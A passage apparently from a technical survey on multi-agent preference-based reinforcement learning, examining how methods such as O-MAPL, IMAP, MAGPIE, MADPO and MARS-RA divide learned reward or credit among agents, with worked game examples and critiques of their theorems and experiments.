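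When they don't coincide, the choice can change the sign of the gain the model learns. The reward network takes the state and one agent's action as input, so in the two-agent game it can learn only one quantity for agent 1, the gain $x$ from cooperating instead of defecting. If the data contain all six pairs of joint actions equally often, the best fit to agent 1's own labels is $x \approx -0.58$. This has the right sign but is closer to zero than the true −1, because the model can't account for agent 2's action. If each agent instead receives a copy of the team label, the best fit is $x \approx 1.46$.

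Zhang and colleagues then remove the distinction between agents by training the whole team on the sum of the standardised rewards, plus the penalty on rare actions. This changes the goal, because the algorithm in their theorem looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is DD in the two-agent game. With accurate individual rewards, agents trained on the sum would learn CC. With the restricted network and per-agent labels, the sum is $-0.58(c_1 + c_2)$ before standardisation, so the agents would learn DD, the worst outcome for the team.

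The mean squared errors that Zhang and colleagues report for the standardised rewards roughly indicate the network's accuracy. An error of $2(1-\rho)$ corresponds to a correlation of $\rho$ between predicted and true rewards. With all agents taken together, the correlations on diversified data are about 0.78 in Spread, 0.41 in Reference, 0.27 in Tag and −0.02 in Overcooked.

### Dividing values instead of rewards

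To train the team, Zhang and colleagues use a value-decomposition network. Value decomposition writes the team's action value $Q(s,a)$ as a sum of terms, one for each agent:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(s,a_i).$$

Because each term depends on only one agent's action, each agent can find its part of the best joint action by maximizing its own term, without searching all the joint actions. Agents can also act on local information after they have trained together.

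A split of values can be useful in this way without revealing any agent's reward. As with local rewards, each term measures an agent's effect on the team, so in one round of the two-agent game, cooperating instead of defecting raises an agent's own term by 2. Values also include future rewards, which can be divided among the agents in more than one way. If the agents play two rounds and will both cooperate in the second, the team's value in the first round is $2c_1 + 2c_2 + 4$, where the 4 is the team reward from the second round. The table shows two ways of dividing that 4.

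| Division of the future 4 | Agent 1's term | Agent 2's term | Implied first-round rewards for CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $2c_1 + 2$ | $2c_2 + 2$ | 2, 2 |
| All to agent 1 | $2c_1 + 4$ | $2c_2$ | 4, 0 |

Both agents cooperate under either division. We get the implied rewards in the last column by subtracting each agent's second-round value, which we take to be 2, from its first-round term. The implied rewards differ between the two divisions, although the team value and the agents' choices are the same.

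### Learned weights for agents and steps

Another approach lets a network learn how much each agent and each step should count. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version called MAPT. It captures dependencies over time and between agents with a cascade of Transformers, neural networks that let each part of a sequence use information from the other parts.

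Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, describe MAPT's prediction as a weighted sum. If $\rho_{i,t}$ is the score for agent $i$ at step $t$, the trajectory's total has roughly the form

$$\sum_t w_t \sum_i w_i\, \rho_{i,t}.$$

The usual cross-entropy loss then compares the totals of two trajectories with the team label. Only the product of the weights and the score enters the total, so a weight of 0.5 with a score of 8 contributes 4, as does a weight of 0.8 with a score of 5. The label therefore can't determine an agent's score and weight separately, or how the total divides between agents. The learned division depends on the architecture and on how training proceeds.

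Zhu and colleagues report that the reconstructed reward closely resembles reward functions designed by experts. Kou and colleagues plotted MAPT's predictions against the true team reward on one task and concluded that MAPT failed to reconstruct it. They were presenting a rival method and deliberately mixed agents of different skill in their recordings, so this is evidence that the match can fail, but not that it usually does. In their setting all agents receive the same reward, so even a perfect match would validate only the team's total reward.

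The task comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. Kou and colleagues also trained policies on MAPT's rewards, after giving the reward model additional labels for single agents. On medium-quality data for a battle between two groups of three marines, the team trained on MAPT's rewards had an average return of 11.1, compared with 7.68 for the same learning algorithm with the true rewards. On medium-quality data for another map, *corridor*, MAPT's rewards led to an average return of 0.63, compared with 10.4 for the true rewards. A team's return can therefore make its reward model seem better or worse than it is.

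### Learning values directly from team labels

O-MAPL, the method of Bui and colleagues, skips the reward model and learns action values directly from team labels. It relies on a relation between rewards and "soft" values. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be how often the recorded agents chose the joint action $a$ in state $s$. The soft value of a state is

$$V(s) = T \log \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/T},$$

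a smoothed version of the highest action value, which the temperature $T$ controls. The reward is what remains of an action's value after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Each soft Q-function therefore corresponds to exactly one reward function. Bui and colleagues insert this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit $Q$ to the labels. A second loss keeps $V$ close to the soft maximum of $Q$.

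$Q$ and $V$ are weighted sums of local functions $q_i$ and $v_i$, respectively, plus a bias. $v_i$ takes only agent $i$'s observation as input, while $q_i$ takes the agent's observation and action. Additional networks compute the weights, which are non-negative.

The training objective also includes a term $\phi(R) = R - \tfrac12 R^2$ to keep rewards from growing without limit. It is highest at $R = 1$, so it pulls the team reward towards 1 at every step. This helps choose between rewards that fit the labels equally well. In one round of the two-agent game, the labels determine the team rewards 4, 2, 2 and 0 only up to an added constant. If all four joint actions are equally common, the term favours subtracting 1 from each reward. It also favours spreading the team reward evenly across time steps. The term depends only on the team reward, so it doesn't affect how that reward is divided between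 agents.

Bui and colleagues prove that the likelihood objective is concave in the local Q-functions and in the weights, and infer that training converges to a unique solution. Concavity rules out inferior local optima but doesn't make the solution unique. With equal weights, for example, adding 1 to $q_1$ and $v_1$ and subtracting 1 from $q_2$ and $v_2$ leaves both totals unchanged. In the practical algorithm, the bias in $Q$ can depend on all the agents' observations and actions. The bias alone could then represent the team's action value, leaving the local Q-functions undetermined.

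This freedom does little harm because the final policies depend only on the totals. Each agent imitates its recorded actions, weighting each one by $e^{(Q-V)/T}$. In one round of the two-agent game with $T = 1$ and all joint actions equally common, these weights are about 3.1 for CC, 0.42 for CD and DC, and 0.06 for DD, so each agent learns to cooperate 88% of the time. Every way of dividing the team reward gives this result, even the true payoffs, under which a self-interested agent would defect.

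Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on 19 SMAC tasks with 2,000 pairs each. In each pair, a rule marked the recording from the better of two datasets as preferred. The win rates below are their results averaged over the tasks.

| Method | How it works | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL | Learned weights for the agents' values | 35.1% |
| IPL-VDN | The same approach with all weights equal to 1 | 32.5% |
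| Behaviour cloning | Imitates the preferred trajectories | 25.8% |
| SL-MARL | Learns a reward first, then a policy | 24.4% |
| IIPL | Each agent learns separately from the labels | 22.8% |

IIPL did worse than plain imitation, perhaps because each agent's model has to account for the team label on its own. The gap between O-MAPL and IPL-VDN is small compared with the standard deviations on individual tasks, which are often above 20 points. With labels from GPT-4o, a language model, O-MAPL's average rose to 38.5%. O-MAPL also had the highest returns on three simulated robots from the MAMuJoCo benchmark, where different agents control different joints of a robot. On the Hopper robot, its return was 1,114, against 890 for the best alternative. These results measure team performance, not the accuracy of the local functions.

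### Using the split as a training signal

The division between agents hardly matters for the policies in O-MAPL, but it matters more in IMAP, a later method by the same researchers. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) applies IMAP to teams that receive a reward only at the end of an episode. To label which of two episodes the team did better in, IMAP either picks the one with the higher reward or asks a language model to compare summaries of both. It fits local values to these labels while the team continues to play, using almost the same loss as O-MAPL.

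It then computes a reward for each agent,

$$r_i(s_i,a_i) = q_i(s_i,a_i) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v_i(s_i')],$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's local state. The weighted sum of these rewards, plus a constant, is the team reward. Each agent's policy trains on its own $r_i$, while a shared critic, a network that predicts the team's future return, trains on the total.

This is the same subtraction as in the two-round example, so arbitrary offsets can enter the agents' training signals. If $q_i$ and $v_i$ have the same offset in every state, the offsets amount to harmless potential shaping. But the loss relates $V$ to $Q$ only through their totals, so the offsets in an agent's $q_i$ and $v_i$ can differ. When the agents' local states share information, the offsets can also vary with that information and change behaviour, as in the earlier two-room example.

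Bui and colleagues prove that, with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels on all pairs of trajectories, IMAP's team reward gives the correct returns up to a constant. The theorem doesn't cover the individual rewards $r_i$. The rule-based labels don't satisfy its assumptions because they have no noise.

The printed formula for the agents' training signals is also inconsistent with the paper's claim that their weighted sum equals the team's signal, apart from a constant. The formula adds the change in the critic's prediction to every agent's signal, scaled so that the weighted sum counts it in full for each agent. With ten agents, the sum contains this change ten times, while the team's signal contains it about once. Dividing the term by the number of agents would fix this.

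An ablation tests whether the division is useful by comparing a version of IMAP that gives each agent its own signal with one that gives all agents the team's signal. The win rates in ten-against-ten battles in SMACv2, a newer version of SMAC, were as follows.

| Army | Shared signal | Separate signals |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 31.7% | 33.6% |
| Terran | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Zerg | 26.2% | 27.8% |

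The improvement is about two points each time, which is within the variation between runs. The larger gains came from the method as a whole. In five-against-five battles with Protoss units, IMAP won 44.0% of games with rule-based labels and 48.3% with labels from a language model. A method that first fitted step-by-step rewards to the episode rewards won 27.0%, and training directly on the episode reward won none. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the returns were 3,854 for IMAP, 2,479 for the method with fitted rewards and 1,824 for direct training. As with O-MAPL, these results measure team performance.

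### Teams of language models

Liu and colleagues apply team labels to pairs of language models that work together on one task. For example, one model writes a helper function and the other writes the main program that calls it. The researchers compare two ways of training on the labels.

The first method, MARLHF, uses a reward model that takes the joint history and all the agents' responses as input and outputs one number per turn. The model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the sum of these numbers over turns. The agents then make four joint attempts at each task. The training signal for an attempt is its predicted return minus the average predicted return of the four. Every agent receives this same signal for every turn.

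The second, MADPO, has no separate reward model. It adapts direct preference optimisation, which changes a policy so that preferred responses become more likely relative to a fixed reference policy. The loss is again Bradley-Terry, but with the implied reward

$$\tilde R = \eta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)},$$

where $h$ is the joint history and $\eta$ is a constant. This has a consequence for the division of reward that is easy to miss. If the agents choose their responses independently, each from its own history $h_i$, the joint probabilities are products. The logarithm turns them into a sum:

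$$\tilde R = \sum_i \eta \log \frac{\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

MADPO therefore assumes local rewards implicitly. In one round of the two-agent game, with $\eta = 1$ and a reference policy that cooperates half the time, unlimited labels on all joint actions would give each agent an implied reward 2 higher for cooperating than for defecting. Each agent would learn to cooperate 88% of the time, as under O-MAPL. These implied rewards again measure each agent's contribution to the team.

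The experiments generated the labels from known team rewards. The table shows the scores of pairs of models that could not communicate. The last row gives the scores from training on the true reward with MAGRPO, the same kind of algorithm that MARLHF uses.

| Training | Summaries | Coding | Function calls | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| MARLHF | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
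| MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| True reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |

Team labels were nearly as good as the true reward for writing summaries but much worse for function calls. On travel plans, MADPO left the team worse than before training. The scores measure the joint output's quality, and the true reward is defined for the team as a whole, so there were no individual rewards to compare with the learned ones.

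### Is good team behaviour enough?

Arguably, none of this is a defect. Two language models that summarise the same post have no interests of their own. Their designer wants a good summary, so a division of the reward is useful to the extent that it helps the models produce one. Similarly, it makes little sense to ask whether IMAP recovered the "true" reward of a StarCraft marine if the marines have only ever had a team reward.

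This is right for a fixed team with a single objective, so Bui and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had little reason to check individual rewards. It doesn't apply when the agents represent different people or firms, because each agent then has its own reward, which may conflict with the team's.

Even for a cooperative team, a high score is limited evidence about the learned reward. Zhang and colleagues trained teams on the diversified Overcooked data with three algorithms. Two averaged returns of about 239, while the third, MAIQL, averaged 17. Liu and colleagues tried MARLHF with an algorithm that trains a central critic. On summaries, it scored 95.2 with true rewards, better than MAGRPO, but 23.9 with learned rewards. A learned reward that works well with one training algorithm may therefore fail with another, so a developer who wants to reuse it should test the reward itself.

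| Method | Label | Inputs to each agent's part | How the method combines agents | Division it favours | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Per-agent in the loss, unspecified in the simulation | State, own action | Sum of standardised rewards | Smooth over time | Returns, reward error without results per agent |
| MAPT (Zhu and colleagues) | Team | Agents' records over time | Learned weights | Whatever the network learns | Performance, resemblance to expert-designed rewards |
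| O-MAPL (Bui and colleagues) | Team | Own observation and action | Weighted sum of values | Team reward near 1 at each step, open between agents | Win rates, returns |
| IMAP (Bui and colleagues) | Team | Own local state and action | Weighted sum of values | Contribution to the team, up to offsets | Win rates, returns |
| MARLHF (Liu and colleagues) | Team | Joint history, all responses | One shared reward | Equal credit | Task scores |
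| MADPO (Liu and colleagues) | Team | Own history and response | Sum of log-probability ratios | Contribution to the team | Task scores |

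## Do separate judgments of each agent solve the problem?

Team labels don't determine how reward is divided among the agents, so an obvious remedy is to ask a judge about the agents separately. The judge can compare two joint trajectories for one named agent, or compare two agents within one trajectory. Either comparison can be based on what an agent earned or on what it contributed, meaning what the team would lose if that agent defected. The table shows all four questions for the two-agent game.

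| Question | Values compared | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Did agent 1 earn more in DC than in CC? | 3 and 2 | 0.73 |
| Did agent 1 contribute more in DC than in CC? | 0 and 2 | 0.12 |
| In DC, did agent 1 earn more than agent 2? | 3 and −1 | 0.98 |
| In DC, did agent 1 contribute more than agent 2? | 0 and 2 | 0.12 |

The questions about earnings concern individual rewards, while those about contributions concern credit. With enough comparisons of one agent's trajectories, an analyst can recover that agent's reward or credit up to a constant and, in some data, potential shaping. But separate judges may be noisy to different degrees, so the recovered rewards can be on different scales, which matters when they are added together.

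### One teacher for each agent

In MAGPIE, a method by Mu and colleagues, each agent has its own judge, called a teacher, that compares short segments of joint play by that agent's contribution to the team. A Bradley-Terry model turns each teacher's labels into a reward function $\hat r_i(s,a)$, and the team reward is the sum of these functions. QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperating agents, trains the team on that sum while the teachers keep labelling new segments.

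Mu and colleagues make seven assumptions, two of which matter most. The alignment assumption is that if one agent alone changes its policy, its teacher prefers the result exactly when the team's true expected return rises. The other assumption limits harm by requiring that if such a change raises agent $i$'s return, any fall in the other agents' combined return is smaller than that gain.

The two-agent game violates both assumptions if the teachers judge earnings. When agent 1 defects from CC, it gains 1, agent 2 loses 3 and the team loses 2. If the teachers judge contributions instead, each agent's reward is $2c_i$ and both assumptions hold. So MAGPIE is a method for learning credit in teams without serious conflicts of interest.

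The theorems guarantee a Nash equilibrium of a game in which every agent's payoff is the team reward. In the two-agent game, that equilibrium is CC. In Theorem 1, the agents reach such an equilibrium by changing policy one at a time, whenever the agent's teacher approves. Each change raises the team return and there are finitely many policies, so the process must stop at a point where no agent can improve the team return alone. The proof requires arbitrarily long segments and a query for every candidate policy, so Mu and colleagues treat it as a conceptual result.

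An equilibrium of this kind can still be poor. Suppose two agents earn the team 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can do better by switching alone, so the process could stop there.

### Adding rewards with different scales

Theorem 2, which covers the version that MAGPIE uses, is false as stated. According to the theorem, if the learned rewards agree perfectly with the teachers' preferences, any joint policy that maximises the sum of those rewards is an equilibrium for the true team reward.

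Suppose agent 1 chooses between X, which gives it a reward of 3 and agent 2 a reward of 0, and Y, which gives each agent a reward of 1. Agent 2 has no choice, and the true team reward is the sum of the two agents' rewards. When agent 1 switches from Y to X, it gains more than agent 2 loses, and agent 1's teacher prefers X, so all the assumptions hold. Let the learned reward for agent 1 be 0.3 times its true reward.

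| Choice | True rewards | True total | Learned rewards | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 0 | 3 | 0.9, 0 | 0.9 |
| Y | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.3, 1 | 1.3 |

The learned rewards still agree with both teachers, because 0.9 is more than 0.3 and 0 is less than 1. But the learned total is highest for Y, even though agent 1 could raise the true team reward by switching to X. This reversal happens whenever agent 1's factor is below 0.5. The proof fails where it assumes that the learned returns equal the true ones, because agreement with a teacher's preferences guarantees only that they have the same order.

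The later theorems don't fix this. Under Theorem 3, each learned reward approaches $\alpha r_i + \beta$ with unlimited data, for some positive $\alpha$ and some constant $\beta$. The theorem applies to one agent at a time, so $\alpha$ can differ between agents. Theorem 4 cites this result but uses a single $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all agents. Separate scales are a problem even when every trajectory has the same length, whereas separate constants would then be harmless because they add the same amount to every total.

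If the scales do match and the error in each agent's reward is at most $\epsilon_r$, then by Theorem 4, changing one agent's policy alone can raise the team's return by at most $2n\epsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$. With three agents and the discount factor of 0.99 from the experiments, this bound is $600\,\epsilon_r$.

### Why a noisy teacher's agent counts for less

Different scales arise when some teachers are more reliable than others. If teacher $i$ has its own value $\beta_i$ of the reliability factor that Lang and colleagues add to the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of its choices are $\beta_i\,(G_i(\tau)-G_i(\tau'))$. An algorithm that leaves out $\beta_i$ treats these log-odds as the differences in return, so the reward it learns is multiplied by $\beta_i$. In the example, a teacher with $\beta_1 = 0.3$ picks X 65% of the time instead of 88%, which is enough to make the planner choose Y.

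Repeating the question doesn't help, because choices alone can't separate a noisy teacher from small stakes.

The consequences are worse when the teachers judge earnings. In the two-agent game, the learned total is

$$(3\beta_2-\beta_1)\,c_1 + (3\beta_1-\beta_2)\,c_2.$$

If agent 1's judge is more than three times as consistent as agent 2's, the first coefficient is negative. The planner then has agent 1 defect and agent 2 cooperate, which gives them true rewards of 3 and −1. A person agent 1 represents therefore has a reason to answer more decisively than their preferences warrant.

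Some noise shrinks large differences in reward proportionally more than small ones, so it is not a simple change of scale. For example, if a teacher with $\beta_i = 1$ answers at random a fifth of the time, a true difference of 1 appears as 0.78, but a difference of 5 appears as only 2.14.

Noiseless teachers cause a different difficulty, because their labels show only which return is higher, as in the noiseless model of *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019). If some reward function fits every label, scaling it up keeps lowering the Bradley-Terry loss, so its final scale depends on the training time, the learning rate and any limit on the network's output. MAGPIE's simulated teachers are noiseless. Mu and colleagues gave every agent's model the same settings and number of labels, which may have kept the scales similar, but they don't report the scales.

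MAGPIE also adds a penalty when a teacher's preferred segment has the lower learned total. The penalty doesn't set the scale either. Agent 1's teacher prefers X and agent 2's prefers Y, so if both label the pair, one penalty applies when Y has the higher total and the other when X does. The sum of the two penalties is smallest when X and Y have equal totals. The experiments gave the penalty a weight of only 0.02, so its effect was probably small.

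### When scale doesn't matter

The scale of an agent's reward does not matter if each agent pursues its own reward. Multiplying agent $i$'s reward by a positive $\alpha_i$ also multiplies its gain or loss from switching policies by $\alpha_i$. The sign does not change, so every best response and every Nash equilibrium stays the same, and only the size of the Nash gap changes.

MAGPIE could use this. Under the alignment assumption, if only agent $i$ changes its behaviour, its own reward rises exactly when the team return rises. A game in which each agent maximises its own learned reward therefore has the same equilibria as the team game, however those rewards are scaled. In the example, agent 1 would compare 0.9 with 0.3 and choose X.

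Summing the agents' rewards also has advantages. It provides the single team reward that QMIX needs, and maximising a correctly scaled sum finds the best joint policy (AA in the earlier example), whereas separate learners might settle on BB. The next question is how an analyst could put the rewards on a common scale.

One way to put the agents' rewards on a common scale is to include an event of known value in the recordings, such as a one-dollar payment to an agent, and divide each agent's learned reward by the learned value of that payment. This requires a dollar to be worth the same to each agent. Using the same judge for every agent helps only if that judge is equally reliable about every role. Standardising each agent's rewards to the same spread removes differences due to noise, but it also removes real differences in how much the agents have at stake.

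A few team labels can do better. Let $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_T$ be the log-odds of the two agents' judges and a team judge on the same pair. If all three follow the Bradley-Terry model, there are fixed weights with

$$\ell_T = w_1\ell_1 + w_2\ell_2.$$

Two pairs are enough to find the weights, provided the agents' log-odds on one are not a multiple of those on the other. Suppose agent 1's judge has $\beta_1 = 0.3$ and the other two judges have $\beta = 1$. The equations are $-2 = 0.3w_1 - 3w_2$ for DC over CC and $4 = 0.6w_1 + 2w_2$ for CC over DD. The solution is $w_1 = 10/3$ and $w_2 = 1$, which exactly undoes the shrinkage. But if the team judge counts agent 1 double without our knowing, the fitted weights will include that doubling.

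*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns a separate reward for each of several parties from that party's comparisons, then combines them with the Nash welfare function, which multiplies the parties' utilities instead of summing them. Rescaling one party's reward multiplies every outcome's product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Y's product is 1 and X's is 0, so Y wins at any scale. But adding a constant to the rewards can change the ranking, and comparisons of equal-length trajectories can't determine that constant. Adding 2 to each reward makes the products 10 for X and 9 for Y, so X wins. The analyst therefore needs a meaningful zero for each party, though not a common unit.

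### What the MAGPIE experiments tested

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three particle tasks and a simulated phone factory. Zhang and colleagues also used two of the particle tasks, Spread and Reference. In the third, Speaker-Listener, a stationary agent sees which landmark is the target and tells a moving agent where to go. The factory has three stages (mounting components, assembly and testing), and an agent at each stage chooses one of three processing speeds. The true team reward counts finished phones and subtracts penalties for overflowing buffers and energy use.

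MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX trained on the true reward in all four tasks, although in Spread it learned slightly more slowly and its final performance was slightly lower. It also performed similarly to QMIX when Spread had three to six agents. Training took almost no extra computing time, for example 13.6 hours instead of 13.5 in Reference.

Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher instead of people. They wrote a rule for each agent that scores segments, and the teacher prefers the segment with the higher score. The rule for the first factory stage rewards local efficiency and the completion rate of the whole line, and penalizes overflow at its own station and the next. This is effectively a hand-designed reward function. The experiments show that comparisons can convey such a function to the agents, but someone still had to design it.

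The rules also build in the alignment that the theory assumes. When Mu and colleagues removed the penalty for conflicts between an agent's preferences and the learned total, performance stayed about the same, though it became slightly unstable late in training. They explain that their teachers already judge contributions to the team, so conflicts are rare. This supports the assumption for cooperative tasks but doesn't test it for agents with opposed interests.

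MAGPIE beat two methods that learn from team labels, including MAPT, but those methods received a random label whenever the agents' teachers disagreed about a pair. Although Mu and colleagues meant this to imitate a person overwhelmed by a complex scene, it assumes the weakness that the comparison should test. They could instead have labelled those pairs by adding up the agents' scores.

The evidence about the individual rewards is a heatmap from Spread. It shows that when the other agents are held in place, each agent's learned reward peaks near unoccupied landmarks. This gives agents sensible credit for covering landmarks, but the heatmap can't show whether their rewards are on the same scale.

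### Comparing agents with one another

A judge who compares agents within one trajectory gives information about the difference between their credits. If $k_i$ is agent $i$'s credit, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(i \text{ contributed more than } j) = \sigma(k_i-k_j).$$

Adding the same number to every agent's credit doesn't change these labels, so they can't show how well the team did. Both agents contribute 2 in CC and 0 in DD. The judge is indifferent between the agents in both cases, although CC is the best outcome for the team and DD is the worst.

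Team labels supply the missing total. If $R$ is the team reward and the credits add up to it, then

$$k_i = \frac1n\Big(R + \sum_j (k_i-k_j)\Big).$$

In DC, the team reward is 2 and agent 1's credit is 2 lower than agent 2's, which gives credits of 0 and 2. If the judge compares earnings instead, agent 1 earns 4 more than agent 2, and the same formula gives 3 and −1, the true individual rewards. So team labels and comparisons between agents can together determine each agent's credit or reward, though neither can alone. Any constant or shaping left in $R$ is divided equally among the agents. As before, the judges must use the same unit.

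*DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun) uses this combination of questions, with labels from a language model, and reports significant improvements over other methods in StarCraft battles with sparse rewards. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies feedback on individual agents to swarms of unmanned boats and distinguishes feedback within an agent, between agents and within a team.

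Mu and colleagues object that comparing agents makes sense only if their roles are similar. In Speaker-Listener, for example, suppose the team earns 1 if the speaker names the right landmark and the listener goes there, and 0 otherwise. Removing either agent's contribution reduces the team's reward from 1 to 0, so by that measure each agent has a credit of 1. The credits add up to 2, so the formula above no longer applies. One can instead give each agent a credit of one half, but the judge would have to know and follow that convention.

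### MARS-RA

*MARS-RA* uses a vision-language model to judge which of two robots contributes more to the team. The model receives the view from each robot's camera and a description of the task. It compares every pair of active robots in both orders, to reduce any bias towards the first image. The method fits Bradley-Terry credits to the answers, converts these credits into positive shares that add up to 1, and uses each robot's share as a potential for reward shaping.

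Potential-based shaping limits the damage from the judge's mistakes. The task's own reward, +1 for success and −1 for a collision or timeout, still defines the goal, and the shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged. Mistakes can still slow learning or lead the robots to a worse equilibrium.

The method was tested on three simulated tasks: two robots pass through a narrow gate, three herd sheep, and four collect balls. In each task, robots may run out of battery and leave for a while. The table gives the success rates with and without the shaping reward, and how often the judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, agreed with a detailed hand-written reward for each robot.

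| Task | Without shaping | MARS-RA | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass Gate | 2% | 52% | 63% |
| Herd Sheep | 6% | 68% | 77% |
| Collect Ball | 3% | 46% | 70% |

An imperfect judge was therefore enough for a large improvement. Smaller open models agreed with the hand-written reward only 43% to 52% of the time, and teams trained with them did worse, though asking more questions helped. Most errors occurred when all the robots faced a wall. The researchers also trained two real robots in a 3D scan of a room, and the robots passed through the actual doorway without colliding in 16 of 25 attempts.

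Asking the judge more questions removes only random errors. *MARS-RA* proves that the credits approach the judge's own underlying scores as the number of comparisons grows. If the judge consistently overrates the robot nearest the gate, that robot's credit will remain too high.

The robots in these tasks have the same abilities, so the results don't answer the objection about roles. Overcooked provides some evidence that different roles don't always prevent useful comparisons. In one kitchen, one agent can reach only the ingredients and the other only the pots, and *MARS-RA* still outperformed SAMA, a method in which a language model sets subgoals.

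### Comparing or scoring

A judge could also give each agent a numerical score. In the robot tasks, learning was less stable and results were worse overall with scores than with comparisons from the same model, but in Overcooked the two performed about equally well. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found that two language-model judges were more reliable at comparing than at scoring on a task where a single lander must come to rest on a pad. The stronger judge gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half of the pairs from the same stage of training were tied, while its rankings contained ties only 2.7% of the time.

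Both judges were only modestly accurate, partly because the hand-written reward used a criterion that the stated goal didn't mention. In many of the disputed cases, the lander was already standing still but received no bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. *MARS-RA* also measures accuracy against a hand-written reward, so some of the "errors" it reports may be reasonable answers too.

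Language models can also assign credit to other language models. *CANTANTE* (2026) gives a model several runs of the same query with different versions of the agents, and the model scores each agent from −1 to 1 in every run. Comparing runs helps the model identify what changed, but if several agents changed at once, it still has to separate their effects. *LangMARL* (2026) reports that replacing its language-based credit for each agent with a shared reward clearly lowers performance in Overcooked and in Pistonball, where a row of pistons moves a ball. Such results show that the credit is useful for training, but not that it is correct.

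### Can a judge isolate one agent's part?

Judging an agent's contribution means imagining what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a recording doesn't show. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) run the alternative, using teams of language models in which everything a later agent reads is in a shared record. They replace one message, let the team continue to the end, and compare the final rewards. The resulting credit is correct on average, with only sampling error. A two-agent team trained on this credit beat one trained with MAGRPO, and the training used 37% fewer tokens than another standard algorithm.

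The same method could help where there is no final reward to measure. A team judge could compare the original run with the altered one, and its answer would be about the effect of one agent's message even though it only looked at whole outcomes. This requires restarting the environment from the middle of a run, which is usually possible in a simulator but impossible in a factory.

Hindsight can also bias a judge, since every step may look better in a run that ended well. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) checks for this bias in a model that scores a single agent's steps and is given the episode's outcome. In household tasks, actions that had no effect received the same score in successful and failed episodes, and the type of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did.

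Labels about contributions need someone who understands the task, but labels about earnings should come from the people concerned or from someone who knows their interests well. A person whom agent 1 represents can say which outcome they prefer without working out who caused it. An outsider who watches the two-agent game sees only the moves and can't tell that cooperating reduces agent 1's earnings.

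Either way, the number of labels grows quickly. A pair of trajectories needs one label for the whole team, but ten if each of ten agents has its own judge. Comparing every pair of the ten agents at each step of one 25-step trajectory takes 1,125 answers, or 2,250 if each pair is judged in both orders. MAGPIE collects 300 labels per agent in each round, so with three agents, a person who took ten seconds per label would need two and a half hours per round. In *MARS-RA*, four robots that decide every 32 steps over a training run of 50 million steps would generate up to 19 million comparisons. People could not judge that many, and even automated judges can be expensive. On samples from four benchmarks for locating errors, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* reports that using a leading language model as judge costs tens to hundreds of times as much as using its own specialised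 scoring model.

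## Does watching the agents act reveal more than comparing their trajectories?

Watching the agents act usually reveals less than comparing their trajectories. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, assuming that the agent acts to obtain that reward. In the multi-agent version, the analyst assumes that the observed policies form an equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given what the others do. The analyst can then learn from an agent's choices how its own actions affect its reward, but often not how the other agents' actions affect it, because the agent doesn't choose those actions.

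In one round of the two-agent game, watching the agents act can reveal that cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1, but not that the other agent's cooperation raises it by 3. Per-agent labels reveal both. The main advantage of watching is that it needs no judge.

### What one equilibrium leaves open

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the feasible reward set as all reward functions under which the observed policies would be a Nash equilibrium. If the two agents always play DD, the feasible set contains every pair of reward functions with

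$$r_1(DD) \ge r_1(CD), \qquad r_2(DD) \ge r_2(DC).$$

Comparison labels on the same pairs would also show that each difference has size 1. Watching the agents gives only the direction of each difference, and only as a weak inequality, so rewards of zero everywhere satisfy both conditions. Nothing constrains $r_1(CC)$ or $r_1(DC)$, because agent 2 never cooperates.

Changing the unconstrained rewards can turn one kind of game into another. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag (S) or hare (H). In their version, each hunter gets 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare, and 0 if they choose differently. If the hunters always choose stag, the feasible set also contains the two other games in the table.

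| Game | SS | SH | HS | HH | Equilibria without random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | SS, HH |
| First alternative | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | SS |
| Second alternative | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 | SS, SH, HS |

In the first alternative, stag is always the better choice, so HH is no longer an equilibrium. In the second, the hunters can settle on SH or HS, which are not equilibria of the original game. If an analyst trained new agents on the second alternative and they settled on SH, hunter 2 could gain 3 in the original game by switching to stag.

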